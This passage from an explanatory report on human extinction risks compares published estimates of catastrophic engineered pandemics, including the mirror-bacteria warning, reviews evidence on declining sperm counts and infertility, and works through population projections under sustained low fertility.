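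If the first step has a 50 per cent chance instead of 1 per cent, the total probability rises to 1 in 10,000. If the failure of public health measures would also leave laboratories short of staff and supplies, so that medicine would then fail in 80 per cent of cases, the total rises to 1 in 1,250. If the chance that people could make the pathogen within a century is also 50 per cent, it reaches 1 in 250. That is 2,000 times the critic's result and only about eight times lower than Ord's, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. A sceptic could lower the probabilities of the other steps just as easily. The chain is useful for finding out where people disagree, but its result is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

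Ord's view of the risk has since become somewhat more mixed. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that Covid-19 had exposed serious weaknesses in health institutions and that governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But Ord was encouraged that companies had developed several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years, and by methods that can detect unknown pathogens and technology for cleaning indoor air. Access to biotechnology kept widening, and language models were likely to speed this up. Ord did not revise the 1 in 30 estimate in the talk.

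### Three estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways and described the results as rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The first of the three methods was an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent for a natural one. Only this method directly measures belief about extinction. However, the organisers did not correct for who chose to answer, and nobody had checked whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities.

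The second estimate started from research on pathogens that might cause pandemics. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the US government's report, had put the yearly chance that an accident in American research would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, because Gryphon had rated the two dangers about equally. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, so the yearly chance of such a catastrophe came to between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

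The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, though they consider it very conservative. If the figure were 1 in a million, their result would be a hundred times smaller.

For their third estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used power laws, very fat-tailed curves that other researchers have fitted to epidemics. Earlier studies had found that the share of chemical and biological terrorist attacks killing more than x people falls roughly as x^(−0.5), so an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. On this curve, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million.

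They did the same for war, with an exponent of 0.41. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons cause a tenth of the most extreme cases. With the same 10 per cent chance that extinction follows, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.5 in a million.

This is the least convincing of the three methods. The terrorism curve has an even fatter tail than the power law Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated it from attacks that mostly killed a few people to one that kills most of humanity. Like the epidemic curves, it leaves out immunity and remote islands. It also leaves out new technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard as the main source of future risk, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

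The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey result of 2 per cent is fairly close to Ord's 1 in 30, but the other two methods give a risk per century of 1 in 7,000 or less. The agreement between the two high estimates is weak evidence, because people who attend conferences on global catastrophe share many arguments and assumptions.

### What the estimates imply about spending

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether so uncertain a risk was worth paying to reduce. They calculated the cost of saving one year of life as

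C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, roughly the price of bringing human and animal health systems worldwide up to basic international standards for a century. For extinction they assumed an R of only 1 per cent, since anyone designing a weapon to cause it would try to defeat medical defences. They put L at roughly 10¹⁶ life-years, supposing that 10 billion people would otherwise live at any one time for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted.

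Because L is so large, even tiny risks justify spending. The cost per life-year came to between 12.5 cents and $1,600, against at least $250,000 for preventing biological attacks of the kind that have already happened. Discounting future benefits at 5 per cent a year largely ignores distant generations, but the survey estimate still gave $1,300 to $52,000, which compares well with much medical spending in rich countries. The two lower risk estimates gave $190,000 or more, which compares poorly with that spending.

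Thorstad disputed the value of L in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Preventing a pandemic secures a long future only if nothing else ends humanity first. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, not 16,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also assumed that the programme would keep biological risk 1 per cent lower in every future century, which seems optimistic for health systems funded today.

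Thorstad let r be the total risk per century and b the part due to biology. If the programme lowers biological risk by 1 per cent in this century only, it saves an expected

10¹² × 0.01b / r

life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century with 10 billion people. The last column of the table applies this formula with r at 20 per cent. In the first row it uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own lower figure of 0.05 per cent, which is the survey result for natural pandemics, because Thorstad's working paper printed it as 0.5 per cent.

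| Method | Extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Cost after Thorstad's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05 to 2 per cent | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Pathogen research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. None of the revised figures beats that.

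Ord replied in an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that it was reasonable to expect humanity to last as long as a typical species, but more contentious to assume that the risk would stay high. Uncertainty also raises humanity's expected lifespan. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance that humanity will last that long adds 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan, even if it would otherwise die out soon. Ord conceded that such expected values come mostly from unlikely, very long futures, and that there are respectable reasons to distrust them for that.

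Ord was more interested in a point in one of Thorstad's footnotes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N and L separately and multiplied them, although a future with many catastrophes is also likely to be short. For example, humanity might be equally likely to face a safe future with no pandemic risk and 10¹⁶ life-years, or a dangerous one with a 4 per cent risk per century and only 4 × 10¹² life-years. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives an expected loss of about 10¹⁴ life-years. The correct figure is 8 × 10¹⁰, over a thousand times smaller, because the pandemic can happen only in the dangerous future, which has far fewer life-years to lose.

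Thorstad's corrections do not affect the chance that a pandemic will kill everyone. Whether or not readers accept them, they can still believe either the 2 per cent estimate or the 1 in 625,000 estimate.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could bring down societies without infecting and killing everyone.

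In a "wildfire" pandemic, a disease is so lethal and contagious that too many essential workers die or refuse to work. Supplies of food, water and power fail, and so does law enforcement. People leave home to look for what they need, which spreads the disease further. Fear alone might start this process even if the risk of infection were low. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection with few early symptoms spreads through most of humanity and causes severe illness only years later.

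In both scenarios, the steps in the chain depend on one another. The collapse of essential services in a wildfire pandemic would stop medicine production and kill people who had escaped infection. A stealth pandemic would weaken the protection of islands, because people would not know to close the harbours until someone noticed the disease. However, it would leave more time to find a treatment if scientists discovered the threat before most people fell ill.

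Gopal and colleagues think that accidental or deliberate releases are more likely than natural outbreaks to cause either scenario. Their argument is about the collapse of civilisation, not extinction. They estimate that 3 billion people would starve if the workers who make and distribute fertiliser were lost. That would be the worst disaster in history, but billions would survive. For extinction to follow, the collapse would have to kill nearly all the survivors, including farmers and islanders who had never relied much on the systems that failed.

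They also propose defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as reliable protective equipment for essential workers, early detection and cleaner indoor air. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie suggested that reusable protective equipment might come down to $10 a person and last 20 years in storage, or 50 cents per person per year. The same stockpile would protect against several kinds of pandemic, making the fifth condition harder to meet for each of them.

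### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists led by the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same version of each main type. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite versions.

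The scientists feared that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants would fail to recognise such bacteria properly, and that the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check could not feed on them. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they concluded the bacteria could spread invasively and cause widespread lethal infection, a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale". The scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells, called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away.

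Mirror bacteria could weaken several of the protections that make extinction by pandemic hard. If they lived in the environment, they would not need to pass from person to person, and like the chytrid fungus, they could keep infecting a population that had already become small. If crops and livestock were vulnerable too, people who escaped infection might go hungry. Isolation would protect people only as long as the bacteria did not reach them.

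It is uncertain how far this would go in practice, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The online commentary *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that the warning about "mirror life" does not extend to mirror viruses, which are very unlikely to be a threat because they could not use the cells of ordinary hosts.

Scientists and ethicists took up the warning in 2025. Researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and at the University of Manchester in September to discuss the risks and what research should be permitted. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The recommendation does not bind governments, but it comes while the first condition in the chain is still unmet, and scientists can keep it unmet by choosing not to build the organism.

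## Measurements of human reproductive health

The fear that humanity is losing its ability to reproduce comes mostly from one measurement, the number of sperm in a millilitre of semen. In 1992 the Danish researcher Elisabeth Carlsen and colleagues pooled 61 studies and reported that the average had fallen from 113 million in 1940 to 66 million in 1990. Only 596 of the 14,947 men gave samples before 1950, according to *Temporal trends in semen parameters among men attending a fertility center* (Omolaoye, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026). The conclusion also depended on fitting a straight line to the data. When another team fitted steps instead, the average dropped during the 1960s and then stayed level. Merzenich, Zeeb and Blettner objected in *Decreasing sperm quality* (2010) that the pooled studies had used different counting methods, mostly on volunteers who did not represent the general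 population.

### Two meta-analyses by Levine and colleagues

The epidemiologist Hagai Levine led an attempt to avoid these weaknesses. *Temporal trends in sperm count* (Levine, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 185 studies of 42,935 men from 50 countries, who gave samples between 1973 and 2011. Levine's team accepted only studies that used a haemocytometer, a gridded glass slide on which a technician counts cells under a microscope, and left out studies that had picked men for poor fertility or for normal results. They also separated men who had caused a pregnancy from "unselected" men, such as students and military recruits, most of whom did not know whether they were fertile. Unselected men are the better guide to the population, because a sample of fathers omits men who cannot become fathers.

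Each study supplied an average concentration and a year. Levine and colleagues fitted a line through these points, gave more weight to the more precise studies, and adjusted for differences such as the men's ages and how long they had abstained from sex. Among unselected men in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, the fitted concentration fell 52.4 per cent, from 99 million to 47 million. They found no significant trend in South America, Asia and Africa, where they had only 30 averages for unselected men and none from before 1985.

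Five years later, Levine, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) added 38 newer studies in a second paper, *Temporal trends in sperm count*, which covered 223 studies, 57,168 men and 53 countries, with samples up to 2018. The average count for unselected men worldwide fell from 101.2 million to 49.0 million, or 51.6 per cent. The evidence from South America, Asia and Africa was still weak. One version of the model gave a loss of 0.65 million a year there, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero, and in another version the margin included zero. Fathers worldwide showed no significant decline, but this offers limited reassurance because men with very low counts rarely become fathers.

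The 2022 paper is best known for its finding that the decline has sped up, from 1.16 per cent a year since 1973 to 2.64 per cent a year since 2000. Much of that increase comes from how the percentages were calculated. Levine and colleagues expressed each yearly loss as a share of the average at the start of the period, which was 101.2 million in 1973 and 65.6 million in 2000. The loss itself rose by about half, from 1.17 million to 1.73 million a year, and the margin of error on the second figure runs from 0.24 million to 3.23 million. They also found that a curve did not describe the whole period better than a straight line. The acceleration may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for a decline.

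In its press release, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported the authors' view that the decline had broad implications for the survival of the human species.

### Objections and newer counts

In AFP's *Sperm count is declining at accelerating rate worldwide* (2022), the sperm biologist Allan Pacey suggested that laboratories had simply got better at the difficult task of counting sperm. Levine and colleagues had replied to a similar objection in 2017, arguing that the haemocytometer is an old method and that imprecise early counts would add scatter to the data without changing the trend. This addresses random error, but Pacey's point was about bias. If poorly trained technicians tended to count too high, better training would lower the average even if men had not changed. In *The future of sperm* (2021), Boulicault, Perret and colleagues note that training and quality control did change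 significantly over the period. To account for the whole decline, laboratories in the early 1970s would have had to report about twice the true number, a large error that nobody can now check by recounting the samples.

Boulicault and colleagues also pointed to missing information in the 2017 data. The men's ages were unknown in more than a third of the samples, and Levine and colleagues had to estimate the year of collection for 45 per cent. In the 2022 analysis, dropping the studies without ages reduced the estimated yearly loss from 1.17 million to 0.94 million, which still amounts to 42 million over 45 years.

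Men who agree to give a semen sample may differ from those who refuse. Levine and colleagues responded to this concern by citing an earlier comparison of military recruits, in which those who gave semen and those who gave only blood had similar levels of reproductive hormones. The comparison is useful, but it cannot show that volunteers in 1975 resembled volunteers in 2015.

Individual studies also report very different sperm counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Declining Sperm Count* observed that some studies from 2005 found higher counts than most studies from the 1970s. Boulicault and colleagues proposed that counts naturally vary widely across places and periods, with little effect on health or fertility. Levine and colleagues replied that natural variation alone would make published trends go up about as often as down, which is not the case.

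Research since then has somewhat strengthened the sceptics' case. *Sperm concentration remains stable among fertile American men*, a meta-analysis published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, pooled 58 American studies of 11,787 men. Unadjusted sperm concentration showed no trend from 1970 to 2018. After adjustment for region and fertility, it fell by 0.35 million per millilitre a year, less than a third of Levine's figure, while the total number of sperm per sample rose.

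Nolan, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Semen Quality*, examined 15,413 men at one fertility clinic in Dublin. The men's median sperm concentration rose from 57 million per millilitre in 2008 to 70 million in 2023, with a low of 44 million in between. *No Evidence of Temporal Decline in Semen Parameters Over 17 Years* found no significant change among 12,151 men at an Indian clinic between 2006 and 2022. Omolaoye and colleagues studied 2,730 men in Abu Dhabi and found that sperm concentration fell sharply in 2016 and then recovered, but the share of sperm that could swim declined for most of the decade.

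Clinic records are a poor substitute for a population sample. If healthier men start coming in for tests, the average rises even though nobody's fertility has improved. Still, a general collapse in sperm concentration should be most visible in clinics, and these three did not record one.

Some recent reviews still accept the decline. One of them, *The Global Decline in Sperm Count and Testosterone Levels* (La Vignera and Condorelli, 2026), also lists conflicting results, including a study of fertile men in ten countries that found no significant trend from 2010 to 2021. Most of this evidence would be consistent with a real decline in some places, partly exaggerated by old counting errors, but not with a steady worldwide fall at the 2022 rate.

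### Sperm counts and the chance of conceiving

The chance of conceiving does not rise in proportion to sperm count. Levine and colleagues cite a study of couples planning a first pregnancy, 430 in all, in which the chance dropped quickly below about 40 to 50 million sperm per millilitre, while higher concentrations made little difference. On this evidence, a fall from 100 million to 50 million would have little effect, but a further fall to 25 million could mean a couple takes longer to conceive.

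Even a low sperm count is an uncertain guide to whether a particular man can father a child. The World Health Organization sets its lower reference value at 16 million per millilitre because 5 per cent of men whose partners conceived within a year have fewer. Only a complete absence of sperm guarantees infertility. Nasr-Esfahani, Naderi and colleagues (2026), in *New Insight Into Male Infertility*, note that some men with low counts conceive while others with high counts cannot. Concentration does not measure how well the sperm swim, whether they are normally formed, or the woman's fertility.

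Delay is also different from sterility. If a couple has a chance p of conceiving each month, the chance that they conceive within n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If couples have a 20 per cent chance of conceiving each month, 93 per cent conceive within a year. If the monthly chance is 5 per cent, only 46 per cent do, so most couples would meet the medical definition of infertility. However, 95 per cent of all couples would conceive within five years if they kept trying. Even at a monthly chance of 2 per cent, 70 per cent would conceive within five years. Many couples would have fewer children than they wanted, especially if they started late, but a population in which most couples met the definition of infertility could still have many babies.

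### Extending the trend

There are two simple ways to project the average forward. It can lose the same number of sperm each year, which gives a straight line, or the same percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ − bt  or  C(t) = C₀ × e^(−kt)

Here C₀ is the average in 2018, t is the number of years since then, and b and k determine how fast the average changes. The 2022 paper contains two values for C₀, 49.0 million from the model for the whole period and 35.3 million from the model for the years since 2000. The percentages in the table compound from year to year, so they are higher than those Levine and colleagues published.

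| Period used | Assumed decline | Average in 2050 (million/ml) | Average in 2100 (million/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–2018 | 1.6 per cent a year | 29 | 13 |
| 1973–2018 | 1.17 million a year | 12 | Zero from about 2060 |
| 2000–2018 | 3.4 per cent a year | 12 | 2 |
| 2000–2018 | 1.73 million a year | Zero from about 2038 | Zero |

The same paper therefore supports two different projections, an average of zero in 2038 or one of 13 million in 2100. If the average started at 49 million and fell by 0.35 million a year, the American meta-analysis's adjusted rate, it would still be about 20 million in 2100.

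The straight-line declines in average sperm count cannot continue all the way to zero. An average reaches zero only when every man has no sperm, so men with high counts would have to run out as soon as everyone else. Counts vary widely, and among the clinic patients in Abu Dhabi, a quarter of samples had 20 million or fewer and a quarter had 92 million or more. If each of those counts fell by 75%, the top quarter would still have at least 23 million, well above the WHO's lower reference value.

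Predicting general infertility from a falling average sperm count requires assuming that the decline is real and worldwide, that it will continue at the same pace for decades, and that no group of men is resistant to the cause. It also requires assuming that people will neither remove the cause nor find ways around it. Researchers dispute whether the decline is real and worldwide, and a trend line fitted to past samples cannot support the other assumptions.

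Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, has made the boldest version of the prediction. He extrapolated current trends and wrote that most couples will be infertile in as little as 20 to 30 years. His foundation helped fund the 2022 meta-analysis but had no part in its design or conclusions.

The claim could be true on the steepest curves in the table if "infertile" means failing to conceive within a year. An average count of 12 million would put most men in the range where conception takes longer. Grantham also uses the threshold to explain why fertility has not already collapsed. He argues that the first halving of the count removed only a surplus, and that the next will reduce fertility.

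Grantham also cites the WHO's estimate that infertility affects one in six people, and says this was "absolutely not the case" 30 years ago, but the estimate doesn't include a trend over time. In BBC Science Focus' *The hidden truth behind Earth's 'spermaggdeon' crisis*, experts said there was no evidence of a global rise in difficulty conceiving, and Pacey attributed busier clinics to better access and less stigma. Scott Lundy, who led the American meta-analysis, told National Geographic that most men with a modest decline in sperm count would still have no trouble conceiving. La Vignera and Condorelli, however, cite research that found fewer unassisted pregnancies in high-income countries. Couples' choices can also reduce unassisted pregnancies, since couples now start trying for children later and use better contraception.

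Grantham's prediction will come true only if the most pessimistic interpretation of the 2022 data is correct and remains correct for another generation. Even Grantham does not forecast extinction on that timescale. In the same essay, he expects 6 or 7 billion people in 2100 and perhaps 2 or 3 billion in 2200.

### Hormone-disrupting chemicals

Grantham blames endocrine disruptors, substances that interfere with the body's hormones. They include some pesticides, as well as bisphenol A and phthalates, which manufacturers use in plastics. Some imitate oestrogen, so the brain reduces the signals that stimulate the testes to make testosterone and sperm. Others block the receptors through which testosterone acts.

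Exposure before birth is the greater worry. Sperm develop with the help of Sertoli cells, each of which can support only a limited number of sperm. A boy acquires these cells before birth and in early infancy, so a chemical that reduces their number in the womb permanently lowers the maximum number of sperm he can produce. The harm will not appear in a sperm count for about twenty years.

Some of these chemicals damage reproduction in laboratory animals. The evidence in people is mostly correlational, because researchers cannot ethically expose pregnant women to a suspected poison. People with more plastic residue in their bodies may also differ in diet, weight and income. Boulicault and colleagues concluded that no study had established the link between these chemicals and sperm trends by following people over time, measuring them repeatedly and allowing for such differences. Even scientists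 who accept the decline are unsure of its cause. "We genuinely don't know why," the reproductive medicine specialist Sarah Martins da Silva said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study of sperm counts over time*.

Falling testosterone is often cited as supporting evidence. La Vignera and Condorelli report declines of around 1 per cent a year in several countries, even after researchers adjusted for age. But testosterone measurements present the same difficulty as sperm measurements. In Undark's *Is Male Infertility Contributing to Falling Birth Rates?* (2025), Adith Arun, a researcher at Yale New Haven Hospital, warned that a change in measurement techniques makes firm comparisons hard.

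In a review, ÓhÉigeartaigh judged it premature to call these chemicals an extinction threat. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and it leaves room for concern about health. The twenty-year delay means a society could raise a generation of affected boys before it understood the problem. But people make these chemicals and can stop, just as they stopped adding lead to petrol. Boys conceived after exposure ended should develop normally, unless the damage passes from parent to child. Some chemicals, however, such as the PFAS used in non-stick and waterproof coatings, break down so slowly that exposure would continue long after a ban.

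### Infectious infertility in Central Africa

The closest real example of mass infertility was caused by infection. In the mid-twentieth century, demographers found very high rates of childlessness in a belt across Central Africa that included parts of Gabon, Cameroon, the Central African Republic and the northern Congo. In many districts more than a fifth of women past childbearing age had never had a child, and in the worst affected districts about a third or more had not. The rate is usually around 3 to 5 per cent in populations with little infection.

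The main cause was probably gonorrhoea, which can scar the fallopian tubes so that sperm cannot reach the egg. Chlamydia does similar damage, and syphilis causes miscarriages and stillbirths. These diseases could spread for decades because they left most of their victims alive and often without obvious symptoms.

From the 1950s, health services treated large numbers of people with penicillin, partly in campaigns against yaws, a disease related to syphilis. Childlessness then fell among younger women but not older ones, as one would expect if infection was the cause, because treatment could not reopen fallopian tubes that were already scarred. Marriage customs and general health care also changed in those years, so antibiotics may not explain the whole decline.

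Whether infertility on this scale shrinks a population depends on how many children everyone else has. If a share s of women are childless and the others have n children each, the population replaces itself when

(1 − s) × n = R

where R is the number of births per woman needed for replacement. If four in ten children die before adulthood, R is about 3.4. With a third of women childless, the rest need about five children each, and some of the worst-affected groups do appear to have been shrinking. With today's low child mortality, R is about 2.1, and the others would need only 3.2. If fertile women had six children each, a modern population could replace itself with 65 per cent of women childless. They might not want six, and that is a matter of choice.

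The Central African epidemic is therefore evidence that an infection can greatly reduce births over a large region while attracting little attention at first. But it was far from universal, and a cheap drug largely ended it.

### What medicine could replace

Medicine can bypass low sperm counts more easily than any other kind of infertility. Since the early 1990s, embryologists have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, so a man with a few thousand sperm can become a father. Surgeons can sometimes retrieve sperm from the testes of men who have none in their semen. Because one donor can father many children, a population needs far fewer fertile men than fertile women. Insemination with donor sperm requires little equipment, and frozen sperm has produced healthy children after more than twenty years in storage. Humanity could survive a catastrophe that sterilised nearly all men but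 spared women, stored sperm and the boys born afterwards.

Female infertility is harder to overcome than male infertility. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which embryologists combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, gets around blocked fallopian tubes like those in Central Africa. It cannot replace a womb, and a woman without usable eggs needs donated eggs. Stocks of frozen eggs are much smaller than those of frozen sperm, and both are lost if nobody refills the liquid nitrogen.

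IVF also operates on a much smaller scale than ordinary reproduction. It produced about eight million babies in its first forty years, while about 130 million babies are born worldwide every year. At a pregnancy rate of 36 per cent per attempt, roughly the European figure, matching annual births would take at least 360 million attempts a year. The Dublin clinic carries out a little over 1,000 a year, so the world would need more than 300,000 clinics of its size. Humanity could survive on a small fraction of today's births, but only while the clinics kept running.

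There is no well-founded estimate of the probability of extinction through infertility. Calculating one would require estimating how likely it is that a cause of sterility reaches nearly everyone, including future children, and that medicine fails to counter it in the half-century before the last fertile women reach menopause. No past case provides a base rate. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence about synthetic chemicals, because industry has produced them in great quantity only since the Second World War and their harm may take a generation to show. Sarah Harper, who directs the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing, told BBC Science Focus that infertility trends "would have to be huge" to affect the world's population, but nobody has yet turned that judgement about plausibility into a number.

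## Population projections under low birth rates

The effects of low fertility by choice are easier to calculate than those of infertility, because demographers have good records of births and a standard way of projecting them. Most projections stop at 2100, when the world would still have billions of people, but a few continue until nobody is left.

### How a population projection works

Demographers' standard method for projecting a population is the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women in each five-year age group. To project five years ahead, they multiply each group by the share who will survive into the next one, then multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age. The surviving babies form the new youngest group. A projection for a single country also includes migration, which cancels out for the world as a whole.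 Repeating these steps twenty times gives a projection for a century.

A simplified example shows why a population can keep growing after fertility drops below replacement, an effect demographers call population momentum. A world starts with 3 billion young people, 2 billion in middle age and 1 billion old people. Everyone lives through all three stages, each lasting 30 years, and as the young grow up they have 0.9 children each, or about 1.8 per woman. Thirty years later there are 2.7 billion young people, 3 billion in middle age and 2 billion old, so the total has risen from 6 billion to 7.7 billion. It reaches 8.1 billion after another 30 years, then begins to fall.

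Momentum makes projections over a few decades fairly reliable, since most of the future parents are already alive. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 was off by only 3.6 per cent. Projections over centuries have no such record. In 2004 the UN projected that the world's population would eventually settle at about 9 billion. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013) calculated that the world would have 2.3 to 2.9 billion people by 2200 if it converged on the European rate of about 1.5 children per woman, and 33 to 37 billion if it converged on 2.5.

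### The newest projections to 2100

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Its central projection peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084 and falls to 10.18 billion by 2100. The 2024 edition was still the UN's main projection in mid-2026, although a new one was due that July, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026).

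Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak, of about 9 billion around 2056. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they calculated that the world's fertility rate is at most 2.19 in 2026, against a replacement level of 2.20. Their replacement level is higher than the usual 2.1 because they allowed for differences between countries in mortality and in the ratio of boys to girls. They acknowledge that the gap of 0.01 is well within measurement error, but fertility had a falling long-term trend in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. In 2025 it was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

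The UN also publishes a low variant, in which women have on average about half a child fewer than in the central projection. In this variant, the world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Projecting the decline all the way to extinction requires assumptions about the birth rates of people whose grandparents are not yet born.

### Four-fifths of all births

*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's 2022 central projection to 2100, then explicitly assumes that fertility in every country rises or falls by 3 per cent every five years until it reaches a chosen long-run rate. It also assumes that life expectancy rises to 100. Its main example uses a long-run rate of 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, which would be an increase for many countries, including China and most of Europe.

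About 120 billion people have been born so far. If the global fertility rate settled permanently at 1.66 children per woman, only about 26 billion more would ever be born, so roughly four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

A short calculation shows where the 26 billion comes from. If each generation is a fraction r of the size of the last, and the first has B births, the total number of births over all generations is

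B / (1 − r)

which is finite whenever r is below 1. The UN expects roughly 110 million births a year around 2100, or 3.3 billion in a 30-year generation. At 1.66 children per woman, r is about 0.8, so the total from then on is about 17 billion. Add the 10 billion or so births expected before 2100, and the result is close to the figure from the full projection.

Geruso and Spears compared several long-run rates:

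| Long-run children per woman | Share of people in 2023 living in countries at or below this rate | Share of all births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 43% | 77% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 38% | 82% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 85% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 19% | 86% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 86% | 2235 | 2270 |

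The third column barely changes, because so many of the remaining births happen before the rates diverge. The dates vary more, with births taking almost four centuries longer to fall below 10 million a year at a rate of 1.8 than at 1.0.

Spears and colleagues calculated what would follow if fertility stayed at a given rate. They declined to say how likely that is, so these projections are not forecasts.

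### The chance of staying below replacement

In *Probabilistic population forecasting*, Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) extended the UN's statistical method to 2300 and adjusted the results after a panel of demographers reviewed them. They estimated a 90 per cent chance that global fertility will be below replacement in 2250, and the same chance for 2300. Geruso and Spears describe this as a 90 per cent chance that fertility will remain below replacement until 2300, which is a slightly stronger claim because fertility could recover and fall again between those dates.

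Even so, Raftery and Ševčíková's median projection for 2300 is 7.5 billion people, almost as many as today. *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater 2023) gives their 95 per cent range as 2.3 to 25.8 billion. Fertility can stay below replacement for a long time with little effect on total population if it falls slowly and remains only slightly below.

Their lower figure is probably too high. They started from the UN's 2019 data, but births since then have been lower than those data implied, and they assumed that global fertility would never fall below 1.2 children per woman. They calculated that if fertility stayed at that rate from 2250 onwards, the population would drop by 98 per cent in two centuries and humanity would be on a path to extinction. They thought it plausible that people would act well before then. That may be right, but they built that assumption into the forecast, so the forecast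 cannot be evidence for it.

### How long extinction would take

The time to extinction needs only one line of arithmetic. With little child mortality, replacement is about 2.07 children per woman, slightly more than two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few children die before adulthood. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.07, or 80 per cent, as large as the last. The number of generations it takes to fall from 10 billion people to the forecasters' threshold of 5,000 is

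ln(10,000,000,000 / 5,000) / ln(2.07 / 1.66) ≈ 66

At 30 years a generation, that is about 2,000 years. At 1.0 it takes 20 generations, or 600 years.

| Children per woman | Years for the population to halve | Years from 10 billion to 500 million | Years from 10 billion to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 150 | 640 | 3,100 |
| 1.66 | 94 | 410 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 280 | 1,350 |
| 1.2 | 38 | 165 | 800 |
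| 1.0 | 29 | 125 | 600 |

This shortcut ignores momentum and longer lives, so the early stages would take longer than in the table. The halving times are still about right. In Spears and colleagues' full projection at a fertility rate of 1.2, the population halves in 40 years, from 1 billion in 2340 to 500 million in 2380.

Some published extinction dates are much earlier. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) project extinction in 2394. The ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they assumed it would keep falling by the same percentage every five years. Under this assumption, fertility falls to roughly half a child per woman by 2124, lower than in any country today, and continues to fall. The projected population is 2.8 billion in 2124, 363 million in 2174 and under 2,000 by 2324. The calculation shows the effect of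 an endless decline in fertility, but five years of data that include the Covid-19 pandemic are no reason to expect one.

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) projects the world's population if fertility levels off. The population falls to 10,000 in 3002 if fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, and in 2434 if it settles at 0.6. The date of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on whether fertility levels off and at what rate.

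### A few hundred million people

Geruso and Spears worry that low birth rates could make humanity small enough for a disaster to wipe it out. Low fertility would then raise the risk of extinction from other causes. They do not expect the projected decline to continue until the last couple has one child.

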